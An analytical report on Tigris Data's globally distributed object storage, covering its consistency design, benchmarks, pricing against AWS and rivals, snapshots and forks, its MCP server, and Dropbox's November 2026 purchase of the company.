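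Tigris's descriptions of the delay vary. Tigris Data's *Consistency* describes it as "typically sub-second", while Iaso and Schilling wrote that it was usually single-digit seconds at most. Iaso (2026), in *Conflict resolution is “fun”*, also gave the longer figure, but added that the delay could reach minutes when too many objects changed at once.

People in two regions can also write to the same object at nearly the same time. Both gateways commit to their own databases and report success, and the workers then exchange the two versions. FoundationDB's version numbers can't be used to tell which is newer, because each cluster counts from its own starting point, so Tigris compares clock times and keeps the later write everywhere.

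This rule can lose work. If two people download the same settings file, make different changes and upload their versions from Frankfurt and San Jose half a second apart, the San Jose version replaces the Frankfurt one, even though Tigris reported both uploads as successful. Conditional writes don't fully prevent this in a global bucket, because each gateway may check the condition against an out-of-date record.

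The rule also relies on accurate clocks. Tigris usually keeps its servers within about 10 microseconds of standard time, but it stamps writes in nanoseconds, which are a thousand times shorter. Iaso describes a put and then a delete in Chicago, handled by two servers whose clocks differed very slightly. The delete came second but got the earlier timestamp. Chicago removed the object, but Singapore kept it because the delete appeared older than the put, so the deleted object reappeared. Tigris now refuses to record a delete that appears older than the object. The server checks its clock again every 100 milliseconds, up to five times, and reports an error if the delete still appears older.

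By 2025 developers could require reads to return the latest version, either for a whole bucket or for individual requests. Tigris then sent the operations through one leader region. An earlier edition of Tigris Data's *Consistency* warned that requests from far away would again have to make the long trips that a global bucket avoids. In a forum thread, *Tigris Consistency Questions*, the company explained that developers had to mark both the write and the later reads. Unmarked reads could still return old data.

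### The alternative: one bucket and a delivery network

Before Tigris, the standard way to serve files around the world was to keep one bucket in one region and put a content delivery network (CDN) in front of it. A CDN is a set of caches in many cities. Amazon sells one called CloudFront, and Fly.io's launch announcement describes a private one built across six continents to serve a blog's pictures.

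Tigris performs much like a CDN for a popular picture that never changes. With a CDN, the first reader in California waits while the picture is fetched from Frankfurt, and later readers get the local copy. Large CDNs have caches in hundreds of places, while Tigris launched in ten, so a reader in Nairobi or Lima might well be closer to a CDN cache. Tigris Data has nevertheless told developers that they don't need a CDN.

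The arrangements differ more when data changes. A CDN keeps its copy until a set time runs out or the developer tells it to discard the copy. If the developer sets that time to a day, readers may get an outdated picture for up to a day. A Tigris gateway checks its database first, so it can stop using a cached copy as soon as the new record arrives, normally within seconds. A CDN also does little to help someone uploading from Sydney to a bucket in Frankfurt, whereas Tigris accepts the upload in Sydney.

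The conventional bucket has its own advantage: one region sets the order of all writes. Regions therefore can't conflict, and a program that skips the CDN gets the latest version from anywhere. Google Cloud, for example, promises the latest version worldwide, except for public objects that caches may hold.

Tigris's original design suits files that people in many places read but few change, such as pictures, videos and finished model weights. It works less well for files that programs in several regions keep updating.

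### What changed by 2026

Tigris eventually accepted that global buckets didn't suit every customer. Some had to keep data in a particular country, and others had systems that depended on knowing exactly where it was. *Introducing Multi-Region and Dual-Region Buckets* (Myriel, 2026) announced a choice of four bucket types in March 2026.

| Bucket type | Where Tigris keeps the contents | What a reader in another region gets |
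|---|---|---|
| Global | One region at first, then wherever people read them | Possibly an older version for a short time |
| Multi-region | Two or more regions that Tigris picks, in the US or in Europe | The latest version |
| Dual-region | The regions that the customer names, usually two | Possibly an older version for a short time |
| Single-region | One region | The latest version, with a longer wait |

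Global buckets are still the default, but Myriel recommended multi-region buckets for most new production work. This was a big change for Tigris, which had at first told developers not to think about location.

In a multi-region bucket, the gateway sends each write to a leader, which commits it and queues the usual copies. The gateway also pushes the change directly to the other regions in the group and waits for a reply before it reports success. If all of those pushes fail, the gateway reports an error, but the leader has already saved the write and the queue will still deliver it. The developer's program may therefore receive an error for a write that appears in every region a few seconds later. Iaso says Tigris would extend the S3 commands if this became a problem in practice.

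Iaso's diagram also shows the gateway reporting success when only one of two follower regions has the change. That seems to conflict with the promise of the latest version everywhere. A reader near the region that missed the change could get old data unless the gateway there first checks with another region, and Iaso doesn't describe such a check. This shouldn't happen in Europe, where Tigris lists only Amsterdam and Frankfurt, which leaves one follower. In the US it lists three regions, which leaves two.

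Tigris also now describes its storage as built on its own hardware, so it depends less on Fly.io's drives and other companies' object stores than it did in 2024. The basic design Chaudhary described in his 2026 talk is otherwise the same as at launch, with local gateways and caches, a FoundationDB cluster in each region, and a queue inside the database.

Growth has put some strain on that design. In each region, all customers share one main FoundationDB cluster, and Tigris copies all metadata to every region, even for buckets stored in only one. A customer who changes many objects can therefore slow down copying for everyone else. Iaso wrote in September 2026 that Tigris planned to divide customers among several sets of clusters, with a separate set for any customer large enough to need one. Dropbox agreed to buy the company two months later, and will probably have to finish that work early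 if it wants to bring in large AI customers.

### How fast it is

Tigris ran the best-known test itself. In *Small Objects, Big Gains*, Tariq compared Tigris with Amazon S3 and R2, Cloudflare's S3-compatible store. A rented Oracle server in San Jose loaded 10 million 1-kilobyte objects into each store, then carried out a million operations, 80% of them reads. Loading took 6,711 seconds with Tigris, 8,826 with S3 and 72,063 with R2. Half of Tigris's reads finished within 5.4 milliseconds, compared with 22.4 for S3. Tigris handled about 3,300 reads a second and S3 about 890.

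Tariq's comparison with R2 contains a mistake. The headline figure, that Tigris reads small objects 86.6 times as fast, comes from a table in which R2's read results are identical to its write results. The table lists 42.6 reads a second for R2, but R2 completed 800,000 reads in 4,705 seconds, or 170 a second, which matches Tariq's text. The time within which 90% of R2's reads finished is 681 milliseconds in the table and about 199 in the text. Using the text's figure, Tigris was still about 25 times as fast.

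Objects of 1 kilobyte are also the best case for Tigris, because their contents fit inside the database record. And the test server was outside Amazon's network. Tigris Data's *Performance Metrics* defends that choice by saying that many of the company's customers spread their computing over smaller clouds.

An outside test in mid-2026 gives a more balanced comparison. Søren Bramer Schmidt, a co-founder of the database company Prisma, was looking for storage for Prisma's new hosting service. He had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a program that made 1,000 reads and 1,000 writes of 10-kilobyte files, one after another, and deploy it to six regions. With the largest set of files, about 5 gigabytes, Tigris took 266 seconds on average and R2 took 861. R2 was slower in all six regions, taking 2.0 times as long as Tigris in Paris and 7.7 times as long in Singapore.

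Schmidt then tested S3 as well, from Frankfurt. The table shows the typical time for a small read and the average speed for a single 50 MiB file (a MiB is about 5% larger than a megabyte).

| Store | Median small read | Upload | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigris | 14 to 18 ms | 60 MiB/s | 81 MiB/s |
| Amazon S3 | 32 ms | 91 MiB/s | 83 MiB/s |
| Cloudflare R2 | About 85 ms | 18 MiB/s | 25 MiB/s |

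Tigris was about twice as fast as S3 for small reads, compared with about four times as fast in Tariq's test. Amazon's faster storage class, S3 Express One Zone, responded in about 7 milliseconds when the program ran beside it in Ireland. Schmidt's results partly address the objection about the test server's location, since S3's small reads took 32 milliseconds from both inside and outside Amazon's network.

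Tigris was much less consistent than S3, however. About 1% of its small reads took more than 300 milliseconds. This is a minor nuisance for one program, but a bigger problem for a training job in which 100 machines each make a read and then wait for the slowest. If the delays are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one read will take that long. Tigris's upload speeds for large transfers also varied more, ranging from 20 to 96 MiB a second, compared with 82 to 93 for S3.

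Results also depend heavily on the setup. ComputeSDK's *Tigris Storage Benchmarks*, a sponsored page, put Tigris's median download speed at 139 megabits a second in May 2026, about a fifth of Schmidt's average. The test used smaller files, of 10 megabytes, and the page doesn't say where the machine that downloaded them was located.

These tests are more relevant to websites and agents, which handle many small files, than to training large models. The 1,000-GPU job described earlier would need to write checkpoints at 10 gigabytes a second, about 160 times the average upload speed Schmidt measured for a single file. A cluster would reach that speed by sending many pieces at once from many machines, which neither Tariq nor Schmidt tested on Tigris.

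## Tigris and the market for AI storage, 2025 to October 2026

One of Tigris's best-known customers, fal, runs image, video and speech models for other developers on GPUs spread across many clouds. In *How fal.ai offers the fastest generative ai in the world*, a profile published by Tigris, Schilling (2024) explains that fal wants each request to reach a GPU near the user. It uploads finished images in the background so that an expensive GPU can start on the next request immediately. If fal kept its data with one of those clouds, GPUs in the others would have to fetch it from a competitor's network.

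Cloudflare argues that scarce computing power has forced AI companies to move data between regions even within a single cloud, and that egress fees push them to store data and train models with the same provider. Cloudflare has an interest in making this argument because it sells storage without egress fees, but the fees do give companies a reason to stay with one provider.

Specialized GPU clouds made renting chips outside the big clouds more attractive. Tariq (2025), in *Tigris Raises $25M to Build the Storage Layer for the AI Era*, gave CoreWeave and Together AI as examples of suppliers that developers were choosing instead, and predicted the same shift for storage. Beam, which runs developers' AI programs on rented GPUs, had already separated its storage from its computing. According to Tigris Data's profile of the company, Beam wanted its software to work on any server anywhere and ruled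 out storage with egress fees.

### The cost of reading 100 terabytes twice

Suppose a company keeps a 100-terabyte dataset on S3 in Virginia and rents GPUs from two outside clouds in the same month. Each cloud copies the whole dataset once, so 200 terabytes leave Amazon's network. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2* pricing page, the price per gigabyte falls as a customer's total outbound transfer across AWS services rises. The bill at 2026 list prices, counting a terabyte as 1,024 gigabytes, is shown below.

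| Part of the 200 terabytes | Price per gigabyte | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 gigabytes | Free | $0 |
| Next 10 terabytes | 9 cents | $922 |
| Next 40 terabytes | 8.5 cents | $3,482 |
| Next 100 terabytes | 7 cents | $7,168 |
| Remaining 49.9 terabytes | 5 cents | $2,555 |

Making both copies in the same month costs about $14,100. If they fall in different months, the company starts again at the top rate and pays about $16,000. Storing the dataset costs about $2,360 a month at S3's standard price, so making both copies in one month costs about as much as six months of storage.

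Tigris charges no egress fee, but it does charge 50 cents per million read requests. If the dataset consists of 1-megabyte objects, making the same two copies takes about 200 million requests and costs $100. With 100-kilobyte objects, it would cost $1,000.

The $14,100 fee is small next to the $1.8 million chip bill for the 1,000-GPU job described earlier. It grows if the GPUs read the data from S3 again on every pass. Ten passes at each of the two clouds would cost about $106,000 at list prices, though AWS asks customers who move more than 500 terabytes a month to contact it. A sensible team would keep a copy beside the GPUs instead. As Akave's *Cloud Storage Egress Fees Are Costing Your AI Projects More Than You Think* points out, the team then pays for duplicate storage and has to keep the copy up to date.

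The fee is harder to avoid for companies that send generated media to users. A service that makes a million 12.5-megabyte video clips a day and delivers each one once sends out roughly 375 terabytes a month, which costs more than $20,000 at the same AWS prices. This probably explains why so many of Tigris's prominent customers generate pictures and video.

AWS waives the charge for customers who move all of their data off its cloud, but this doesn't help a company that wants to keep its data there and rent chips somewhere else.

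### Funding and data centers

Tigris raised $25 million in October 2025. Spark Capital led the round, and a16z, which had invested in 2024, also took part. The round and Tigris's $6.9 million in seed funding total $31.9 million, not counting a16z's earlier investment.

Tigris planned to spend much of the new money on its own machines. Tariq argued that owning hardware gave the company control over cost and performance, and contrasted this with startups that build on the big clouds. At the time, Tigris stored customers' files in Virginia, Chicago and San Jose and planned to add London, Frankfurt and Singapore, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tigris Data raises $25M for its AI-optimized cloud storage service* (2025).

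The announcement worried some developers who used Tigris through Fly.io. One of them, hakoptak, asked what would happen to the partnership in a Fly.io forum thread titled *Tigris' Series A implications*. Tariq replied that it would continue. Tigris was running one web address for programs on Fly.io and another for everybody else. The general address ran on Tigris's own hardware, and the Fly.io address used that hardware for some parts of the system.

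According to Tigris Data's *Regions*, the second address worked in six regions by March 2026: Ashburn, Chicago, San Jose, London, Frankfurt and Amsterdam. So Tigris had opened two of its three planned sites, but not Singapore, and had added Amsterdam. The Fly.io address worked in eleven regions, including São Paulo, Johannesburg, Tokyo and Sydney. Tigris's claim to run on its own infrastructure therefore held best in North America and Europe. Elsewhere, it still had no region of its own for customers who didn't use Fly.io.

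### Who the customers were

SiliconANGLE reported in October 2025 that Tigris had more than 4,000 customers, a figure it took from another news report. The number doesn't distinguish companies that pay a lot from developers who pay almost nothing, and Tigris gives everyone 5 gigabytes free. In *2025*, a review of the year, Tariq (2026) wrote that growth had "exploded" but gave no figures for revenue, paying customers or data stored.

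Tigris named many customers. Besides fal and Beam, Tariq listed the media-generation companies Krea and Hedra and the hosting company Fly.io. Railway, another hosting company, began using Tigris as the storage behind its own product, Railway Storage Buckets. One contract with a reseller like Railway can bring in thousands of developers who never deal with Tigris directly.

By November 2026, Tigris Data's *Customer stories* also included several companies outside media generation. Goldsky uses Tigris to serve blockchain records, and LogSeam uses it to search huge collections of computer logs. Agentuity runs a cloud for AI agents, and Basic Memory stores the notes that assistants keep about their users. Some of these customers are ordinary data businesses that need cheap storage and fast reads, although Tigris describes itself as storage for AI.

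Tigris's most prominent customer claim, from 2024, is that fal cut its storage costs by 85% compared with clouds that charge egress fees. Tigris hasn't published the bills behind the figure, but it is plausible. At 2026 prices, storing 100 terabytes on Tigris costs about $2,050 a month. That is 85% less than an AWS bill of about $13,650, which a company storing the same amount would reach by sending out nearly 150 terabytes a month. A media service could easily do that. Compared with another store without egress fees, Tigris would save much less, or even cost more. Schilling reports that fal had tried such stores and found them slow and unreliable.

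Some evidence also comes from outside the company. In May 2024 fal's head of engineering posted that fal had more than 100 terabytes on Tigris and had loaded tens of terabytes within hours, and thanked Martin Casado, the a16z partner who backed Tigris, for the recommendation. Fal's choice was therefore not entirely independent, although its engineers still had to be satisfied with the product. Buf, a software company, publishes instructions for running its data-streaming product on Tigris with ordinary S3 settings. Prisma judged Tigris the better fit for its agents after the tests described earlier, but planned more evaluation before building it into its hosting service.

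In *Buckets consistency issue*, Railway customer adamtowerz reported a morning of inconsistent results from a bucket, both in Railway's dashboard and through S3 commands. A Railway employee replied that an underlying Tigris problem might be the cause. The exchange independently confirms that Railway depended on Tigris and shows how a fault at Tigris can affect people who have never heard of the company.

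Tigris's revenue is hard to estimate from the names of its customers. At list price, the 100 terabytes that fal stored in 2024 would bring in about $24,600 a year, and Tigris would need about 400 customers of that size to earn $10 million a year from storage. But fal may well store far more now, and large customers negotiate their own prices, so Tigris's actual revenue could be very different from any such estimate.

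### How snapshots and forks work

In 2025, Tigris added snapshots and forks, two features that suit AI agents particularly well. A snapshot records the state of a whole bucket at one moment. A fork is a new bucket that starts out identical to a snapshot, and a program can change it without affecting the original.

Both depend on never overwriting data. Chaudhary, Iaso and Schilling explain in *Immutable by Design* (2025) that when a program replaces an object in a bucket with snapshots turned on, Tigris writes a new metadata record and keeps the old one. Each record's key consists of the bucket's name, the object's name and a number, which Tigris calculates by subtracting the time in nanoseconds since 1970 from the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Later versions therefore get smaller numbers. FoundationDB keeps its keys in order, so the newest version comes first, and a gateway can find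 it with one lookup however many old versions there are.

A snapshot then needs to be little more than a time. If an agent saves "plan.txt" at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, and a developer takes a snapshot at 11:30, Tigris stores the time 11:30 and copies nothing. When the developer later reads "plan.txt" from the snapshot, the gateway returns the newest version from before 11:30, which is the one saved at 11:00. Taking a snapshot of a 100-terabyte bucket is just as quick.

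S3 can keep old versions too, but only object by object, so to return a bucket to its state at 11:30, a developer has to work out the right version of every object. Chaudhary and colleagues were "pretty sure" that Tigris was the first S3-compatible service to do this for a whole bucket.

A new fork is empty except for a record of its parent and the snapshot it came from. When an agent requests "plan.txt", the gateway looks in the fork first. If it finds nothing there, it looks in the parent's snapshot, then in the parent's own parent, and so on. If the agent saves a new "plan.txt", Tigris puts it in the fork, and later reads stop there. If the agent deletes the file, Tigris leaves a marker called a tombstone in the fork, which stops the search and makes the file appear to be gone, although the parent still has it.

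In *Fifty agents for the price of one bucket*, Myriel (2026) tested fifty prompts against the same 50-gigabyte collection. Each of the fifty agents had its own Tigris fork, so it could write data without affecting the others' results. Full copies would have taken up 2.5 terabytes, but Tigris billed for only 50 gigabytes. At list price, that is $1 a month instead of $50, so the greater benefit was probably not having to make and track fifty copies. For a 100-terabyte dataset, however, fifty full copies would cost more than $100,000 a month, compared with about $2,050 for forks.

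The savings shrink as agents write more. Tigris Data's *Snapshots and Forks* says that customers pay only for changes, but an agent that rewrites a 1-gigabyte file every hour adds 24 gigabytes in a day if Tigris keeps each version. In November 2025, Tigris couldn't automatically delete objects in buckets with snapshots after a set time or move them to a cheaper tier, which are the usual ways to limit storage costs. Developers also couldn't turn on snapshots for an existing bucket, so they had to create a new one and move their data into it.

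Snapshots may be slightly less exact in a global bucket because records take time to travel. A file saved in Frankfurt at 11:29:59 might not reach San Jose until 11:30:01. In the design Chaudhary and colleagues describe, someone in San Jose who read the 11:30 snapshot at exactly 11:30 would miss the file, but would find it if they read the snapshot again a few seconds later.

### A server for AI assistants

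Tigris also built a server that lets AI assistants use its storage. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. For example, a developer might ask an assistant in a code editor to create a bucket. The assistant's model picks a tool from the server's list, the server turns the request into an S3 command, and Tigris creates the bucket.

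The first version of the server ran on the developer's own computer and used access keys from a settings file. Tigris Data's *Announcing the Tigris MCP server* warned that the server could do anything those keys allowed, and that an assistant could confuse objects with similar names. The server could not delete a bucket that still held data, but it could delete the objects inside. Developers could reduce the risk by running the server in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

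Tigris later offered a version of its MCP server hosted on its own machines. According to Tigris Data's *Tigris' MCP Server Goes Global*, developers sign in through a web page, so they don't have to store keys in a file. An assistant can then reach buckets in every organization the developer belongs to. This is convenient, but an assistant that makes a mistake can do more damage.

Tigris Data's *Tigris MCP Server* lists snapshots and forks among what an assistant can create. A developer could have an assistant fork a bucket before each risky job and delete the fork if the job goes wrong. But this protects the original bucket only if the agent doing the job lacks permission to change it.

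The MCP server would be easy for a rival to copy. A new Tigris employee built the first version in about a week by connecting existing S3 commands to an MCP library. Forks would be much harder to copy because they depend on how Tigris arranges its metadata. A rival that overwrites old records would have to change its database first.

### The alternatives

A company that wanted storage for AI in 2026 had several established choices. The AWS prices in the table come from *Amazon Web Services pricing* and the other egress prices from *Cloud egress / data-transfer price comparison*, both small price trackers with data from June 2026. The Tigris prices come from Tigris Data's *Pricing*, and Toolradar's *Tigris Data pricing* listed the same storage price in November. The storage prices for Cloudflare, Backblaze and Wasabi are from 2025 and may have changed.

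| Service | Storage per GB per month | Egress per GB | Reach | Link to a computing business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigris | 2 cents | Free | 11 regions, 6 of them open to customers outside Fly.io | None of its own |
| Amazon S3 | 2.3 cents for the first 50 TB | 9 cents, falling to about 5 | 39 regions | Part of AWS |
| Cloudflare R2 | 1.5 cents (2025) | Free | Buckets in several broad areas of the world | Works with Cloudflare's platform for running web programs |
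| Backblaze B2 | Under 1 cent (2025) | Free up to three times the data stored, then about 1 cent | US, Canada and Europe | None |
| Wasabi | Under 1 cent (2025) | Free | North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific | None |
| GPU clouds' own storage | Varies | Varies | The company's own data centers | Part of the GPU business |

Some of Tigris's competitors are cheaper. The company that copies 100 terabytes to two GPU clouds would pay no egress fee at R2, Wasabi or B2 either, since B2's free allowance covers the 200 terabytes transferred. B2 and Wasabi would also charge less than half as much as Tigris to store the data, at their 2025 prices. It is hard to see why a team that only occasionally copies a big dataset to its GPUs would pay extra for Tigris.

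Tigris is a stronger choice when programs in many places repeatedly read small files. It doesn't charge extra for the copies that a global bucket makes. With conventional services, a customer usually has to set up and pay for a second bucket. In Prisma's test, one global Tigris bucket outperformed R2 even though each R2 bucket was near the machine that used it.

S3 remains the obvious choice for a company that already runs its programs on AWS. Those programs can read from S3 in the same region without an egress fee, and S3 has far more regions than Tigris. S3's speeds were also steadier in Prisma's test. GPU clouds have a similar advantage on a smaller scale. Their storage can be in the same building as the chips, which suits large checkpoints, but a customer that switches to another GPU supplier has to move its data too.

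One of Tigris's selling points is therefore its independence from any computing business. Chaudhary says the data should "follow your compute". A GPU cloud can recommend Tigris without sending its customers to a competitor, and a hosting company such as Railway can offer the service under its own name.

Developers can move from S3 to Tigris gradually with a feature called shadow buckets, which copies objects across as an application uses them. AWS still charges egress fees on each object moved, about $8,000 for 100 terabytes in one month, unless the customer qualifies for the waiver.

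### What free egress leaves Tigris to pay

Tigris doesn't charge customers for sending data out, so it has to recover the cost of its network connections from storage and request fees. If a customer stores one terabyte and sends it out a hundred times a month, Tigris earns about $20 for storage and delivers 100 terabytes. Tigris asks customers with "extraordinary" bandwidth needs to get in touch, but its pricing page doesn't define the term. Backblaze limits free transfers to three times the stored data, which is nominally less generous, but customers can plan around it.

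Tigris charges for reading data in some of its cheaper tiers. Its tier for rarely used files costs 1 cent per gigabyte a month, half the standard price, plus 1 cent for every gigabyte read. A customer that reads everything once a month saves nothing. One archive tier costs 0.4 cents per gigabyte a month to store data and 3 cents per gigabyte to read it, so reading 100 terabytes once would cost about $3,070.

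If people read the same object in San Jose, Chicago and London, Tigris may also store three copies while the customer pays for one. This appeals to customers, but Tigris's need for disks can then grow faster than its revenue.

### Demand for storage and the supply of disks

When Tariq announced the sale of his company in November 2026, he said AI was driving demand for storage on a scale the industry had never seen. He gave no numbers, but there is little doubt that demand is growing, given how many files media services and agents produce.

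In January 2026 Western Digital and Seagate, which make most of the world's hard disks, told investors that customers had already claimed nearly all the high-capacity disks the companies could build that year. Flash memory, which solid-state drives use to store data, had been getting more expensive since late 2025, partly because AI data centers were buying so much of it.

One way a shortage like this affects a small supplier is by raising the price of disks. Suppose customers store 1 petabyte with Tigris, which needs 3 petabytes of disk to protect against failures and keep copies in other regions. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks cost $60,000. The customers pay about $240,000 a year at list price, which also has to cover servers, power, bandwidth and staff. If disk prices rise by half, Tigris needs another $30,000, which it can afford.

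Flash is a bigger problem. At an assumed $100 per terabyte, the same 3 petabytes would cost $300,000. If the price doubled, the extra $300,000 would be more than a year's revenue from those customers. Tigris uses solid-state drives for its caches, but it isn't clear how much of its other storage is flash. Its standard price of 2 cents was the same in March and November 2026, so it hadn't passed on any increase through that price.

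The availability of disks may matter more than their price. The 3 petabytes in the example fit on fewer than 100 of Dropbox's largest disks, a tiny fraction of its fleet. A manufacturer with more orders than disks has good reason to serve the biggest buyers first, especially those that commit to purchases years ahead. A startup with $25 million in new funding can't easily make such commitments. If it orders too few disks, it may have to turn away a large customer or rent space from another cloud. Ordering too many would tie up cash it needs for engineers and new regions.

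In explaining the sale to Dropbox, Tariq wrote that Dropbox's resources would make it easier for Tigris to plan for growing capacity needs and to invest as demand changed.

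## The agreement, the closing and DBX Agent Cloud, November 2026

Dropbox and Tigris signed their agreement on Tuesday, November 3, 2026. Dropbox announced it two days later, along with its third-quarter results, DBX Agent Cloud and new AI features for its own users. According to secwatch.observer, Dropbox submitted its regulatory filing at 9:05 that morning, New York time, and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year.

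It took much less time than that, though the exact closing date is unclear. The press-release site WebWire posted Dropbox's undated completion notice on November 26, but the purchase probably closed a little earlier. November 26 was Thanksgiving, an unlikely day to close a deal, and WebWire had posted Dropbox's announcement of the November 5 AI features a week after their launch.

Even 23 days is quick, because US law requires the companies in many purchases of this size to notify the antitrust authorities and then wait 30 days. Dropbox and Tigris may have filed before they signed the final agreement, or the authorities may have ended the wait early. Tigris may also have been too small for the rule, which for deals of this size depends partly on each company's sales and assets.

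### The terms

Dropbox agreed to pay about $350 million in cash for all of Tigris's outstanding equity, subject to customary price adjustments. Buying the equity gave Dropbox the whole company, including its contracts, machines and debts.

Price adjustments usually reflect the cash, debt and unpaid bills a company has on closing day. For example, if Tigris had $12 million in cash and owed $4 million, a typical formula would add $8 million to the price. Dropbox will probably give the final price in its next annual report.

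Buyers of small technical companies often give the founders and main engineers incentives to stay, such as shares that vest over several years. It is unknown whether Dropbox did this, or whether the $350 million includes any such incentives. These incentives could matter a lot, because few people outside Tigris know how to run and extend its metadata system.

Kelly is almost certainly right that the deal is Dropbox's largest acquisition. The price is about one and a half times what Dropbox paid for HelloSign, its most expensive earlier purchase with a known price. Dropbox kept some other prices private, but a bigger deal among them is unlikely given the $457 million of goodwill left from all its acquisitions.

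The price is also about 11 times the $31.9 million that Tigris is known to have raised, and the deal came 13 months after the $25 million round. These figures don't show how much the investors made, because the size of a16z's 2024 investment and the prices investors paid for their shares aren't public.

The purchase was large but manageable for Dropbox. The table compares the $350 million price with figures from FinancialContent's *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) exceeds Q3 2026 expectations* (2026) and with the cash Dropbox held in June.

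| Measure of Dropbox's size | Amount | $350 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, early November | $7.85 billion | 4.5% |
| Annual recurring revenue | $2.56 billion | 14% |
| Cash and short-term investments, June | $1.114 billion | 31% |
| Free cash flow, third quarter | $252 million | 139% |

Dropbox took a little over four months to generate free cash flow equal to the $350 million price. Free cash flow somewhat overstates the cash available, because it leaves out payments on leased hardware. After those payments, Dropbox generated about $360 million in the first half of 2026, so the purchase cost roughly six months of cash.

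### Where the money came from

Dropbox most likely paid from cash it already had. It could also have borrowed the whole amount from a credit line of up to $400 million, which it arranged with JPMorgan and other banks in June for general corporate purposes (Dropbox, 2026).

Dropbox also sold $1.1 billion of convertible notes within a week of announcing the deal. It planned to use at least $750 million of the proceeds to repay part of an existing loan. That would leave up to $350 million, the price of Tigris, but the matching amounts don't establish that the notes paid for the purchase.

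The planned spending suggests that the notes were not meant to pay for Tigris. According to EconoTimes' *Dropbox Prices $1.1 Billion Notes to Repay at Least $750 Million* (2026), Dropbox expected to receive about $1.082 billion after costs. It set aside about $103 million for hedging, which limits the effect on shareholders if investors exchange the notes for shares, and $175 million for buybacks. That left about $804 million, $54 million more than the minimum loan repayment, and Dropbox also planned to put some of its own cash toward the repayment. The buyers had an option on another $150 million of notes, but even with that money, the amount left after these uses would not have covered the price of Tigris.

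The notes make the purchase easier to afford. They pay only 1.25% interest, or $13.75 million a year, because investors can also profit if Dropbox's shares rise. Dropbox's net interest expense in the second quarter equaled about 6% a year on its total borrowing. If the repaid loan cost about that much, replacing it saves Dropbox roughly $30 million a year.

### What DBX Agent Cloud offered

News reports left it unclear whether DBX Agent Cloud existed yet. IT之家's *云存储服务提供商Dropbox计划收购Tigris Data，拓展企业开发者AI存储服务* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, first described the service as launched that day and later as something Dropbox planned to launch. Both descriptions are partly true. Dropbox had announced a name and a plan, and developers could already buy the storage it meant to start with, but that storage was sold by Tigris, which Dropbox didn't own yet.

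The first product is S3-compatible object storage that a company can buy without any other Dropbox product. Dropbox planned to add a filesystem interface and content processing next, but Tariq gave no dates.

This is a more basic product than the file controls Alkarmi had talked about in August. His comments on the third-quarter results, which FinancialContent quoted, fit the storage business more closely. He saw letting AI companies use the infrastructure Dropbox had built over many years as a new source of growth.

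Dropbox could store Tigris customers' data in Magic Pocket. Tigris keeps its metadata apart from the contents of objects, so it could move the contents to Dropbox's disks and update its records of their location. Customers would keep using the same addresses and commands. Old checkpoints would be good candidates to move, because companies need to keep them but rarely read them.

Other data would be a poor fit for Magic Pocket. Its disks are all in North America, so they wouldn't suit a customer that must keep its data in Europe. Files that agents constantly rewrite would also leave it with many half-empty volumes to clean up. Dropbox may instead contribute mainly its buying power and its experience running data centers, which would help Tigris without combining the two systems.

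### How a filesystem could work on Tigris

Dropbox's own engineers had run into the problem that a filesystem interface is meant to solve. *How two engineer side projects became the agent taking action inside Dropbox* (Horn, 2026) describes the first project, which began when Horn, a Dropbox engineer, wanted to make a model of a futuristic city for his son. He gave a coding agent 3D-modeling software in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. The files were in Dropbox, so he connected the sandbox to them with rclone, a tool that made the online files appear to be stored in the sandbox. The agent could then use ordinary software that was not designed to work with Dropbox.

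A filesystem interface for Tigris would do the same for objects in a bucket. In the simplest design, each file is stored as one object, with the file's full path as its key. When a program opens "drafts/plan.txt", the filesystem gets the object with that key. When the program lists the "drafts" directory, the filesystem finds every key that starts with "drafts/". Reading works well because a get can fetch just part of a large object.

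Renaming is harder because "drafts" is only the start of many keys, not a real folder. To rename it "final" with ordinary S3 commands, the filesystem has to copy every object to a new key and delete the old one. Copying 10,000 files one at a time, at 30 milliseconds each, takes five minutes. Another program that lists the files during that time will find some under the old name and some under the new. If the filesystem crashes halfway through, the files stay split between the two names until something repairs them.

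Tigris could rename a folder without copying the contents of large files because it controls the metadata. It could write a new record for each object, pointing to the same place on disk, and delete the old record. But 10,000 one-kilobyte records add up to 10 megabytes, FoundationDB's limit for one transaction. Tigris also stores small objects inside their records, so renaming a folder of 10,000 thumbnails of 20 kilobytes each would require rewriting 200 megabytes in at least 20 transactions, and the rename would no longer happen all at once.

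Most filesystems solve this by giving each folder a permanent number and recording its files under that number. A rename then changes one record, however many files the folder contains, but reading a file takes more lookups. To find "final/chapter1/notes.txt", the system looks up "final", then "chapter1" inside it, then "notes.txt" inside that. Tigris reads small objects quickly partly because it can find each record from its full name. To use folder numbers, it would have to accept some extra lookups, cache the numbers, or keep both kinds of index in sync.

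For partial edits, Tigris could instead store large files in 4-megabyte blocks, as Magic Pocket does, so that a small change adds only one new block. Its gateways would join the blocks whenever a program requests the whole object through S3.

Even when files are split into blocks, a small edit can require a large upload. Suppose an agent adds a line to a log every second. If the filesystem saves a 4-megabyte block each time, it uploads 14.4 gigabytes an hour for a few hundred kilobytes of new text. If it collects the lines on the local machine and uploads once a minute, it uploads only 240 megabytes an hour, but a crash can lose up to a minute of the log, and programs on other machines have to wait longer to read the new lines.

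Sharing makes this delay more serious. Programs on one computer rely on reading each other's changes almost at once, but changes in a global Tigris bucket can take seconds to reach another region. If Tigris instead sends every write through one leader region, a program in Frankfurt whose leader is in San Jose waits at least 90 milliseconds for each save. An agent that saves 1,000 small files one after another would wait at least a minute and a half. Tigris will probably need to keep a filesystem's leader near the agent that uses it, or let customers choose between speed and up-to-date reads.

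### Turning files into input for a model

The planned content processing would turn documents, images, audio and video into what Tariq called "AI-ready inputs." Neither announcement included an explanation of how, but AI developers already do this work with a fairly standard set of steps.

For a document, the software first extracts the text, using character recognition if the pages are scans. It then splits the text into short passages, calculates an embedding for each and stores the embeddings in an index, each linked to its page. A contract of 200 pages might have 100,000 words. Passages of 300 words would give about 330 embeddings of 4 kilobytes each, or 1.3 megabytes in total. When someone asks how to end the contract, the software calculates an embedding of the question and finds the five closest passages. The model then reads about 2,000 tokens instead of roughly 130,000, which is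 faster and much cheaper.

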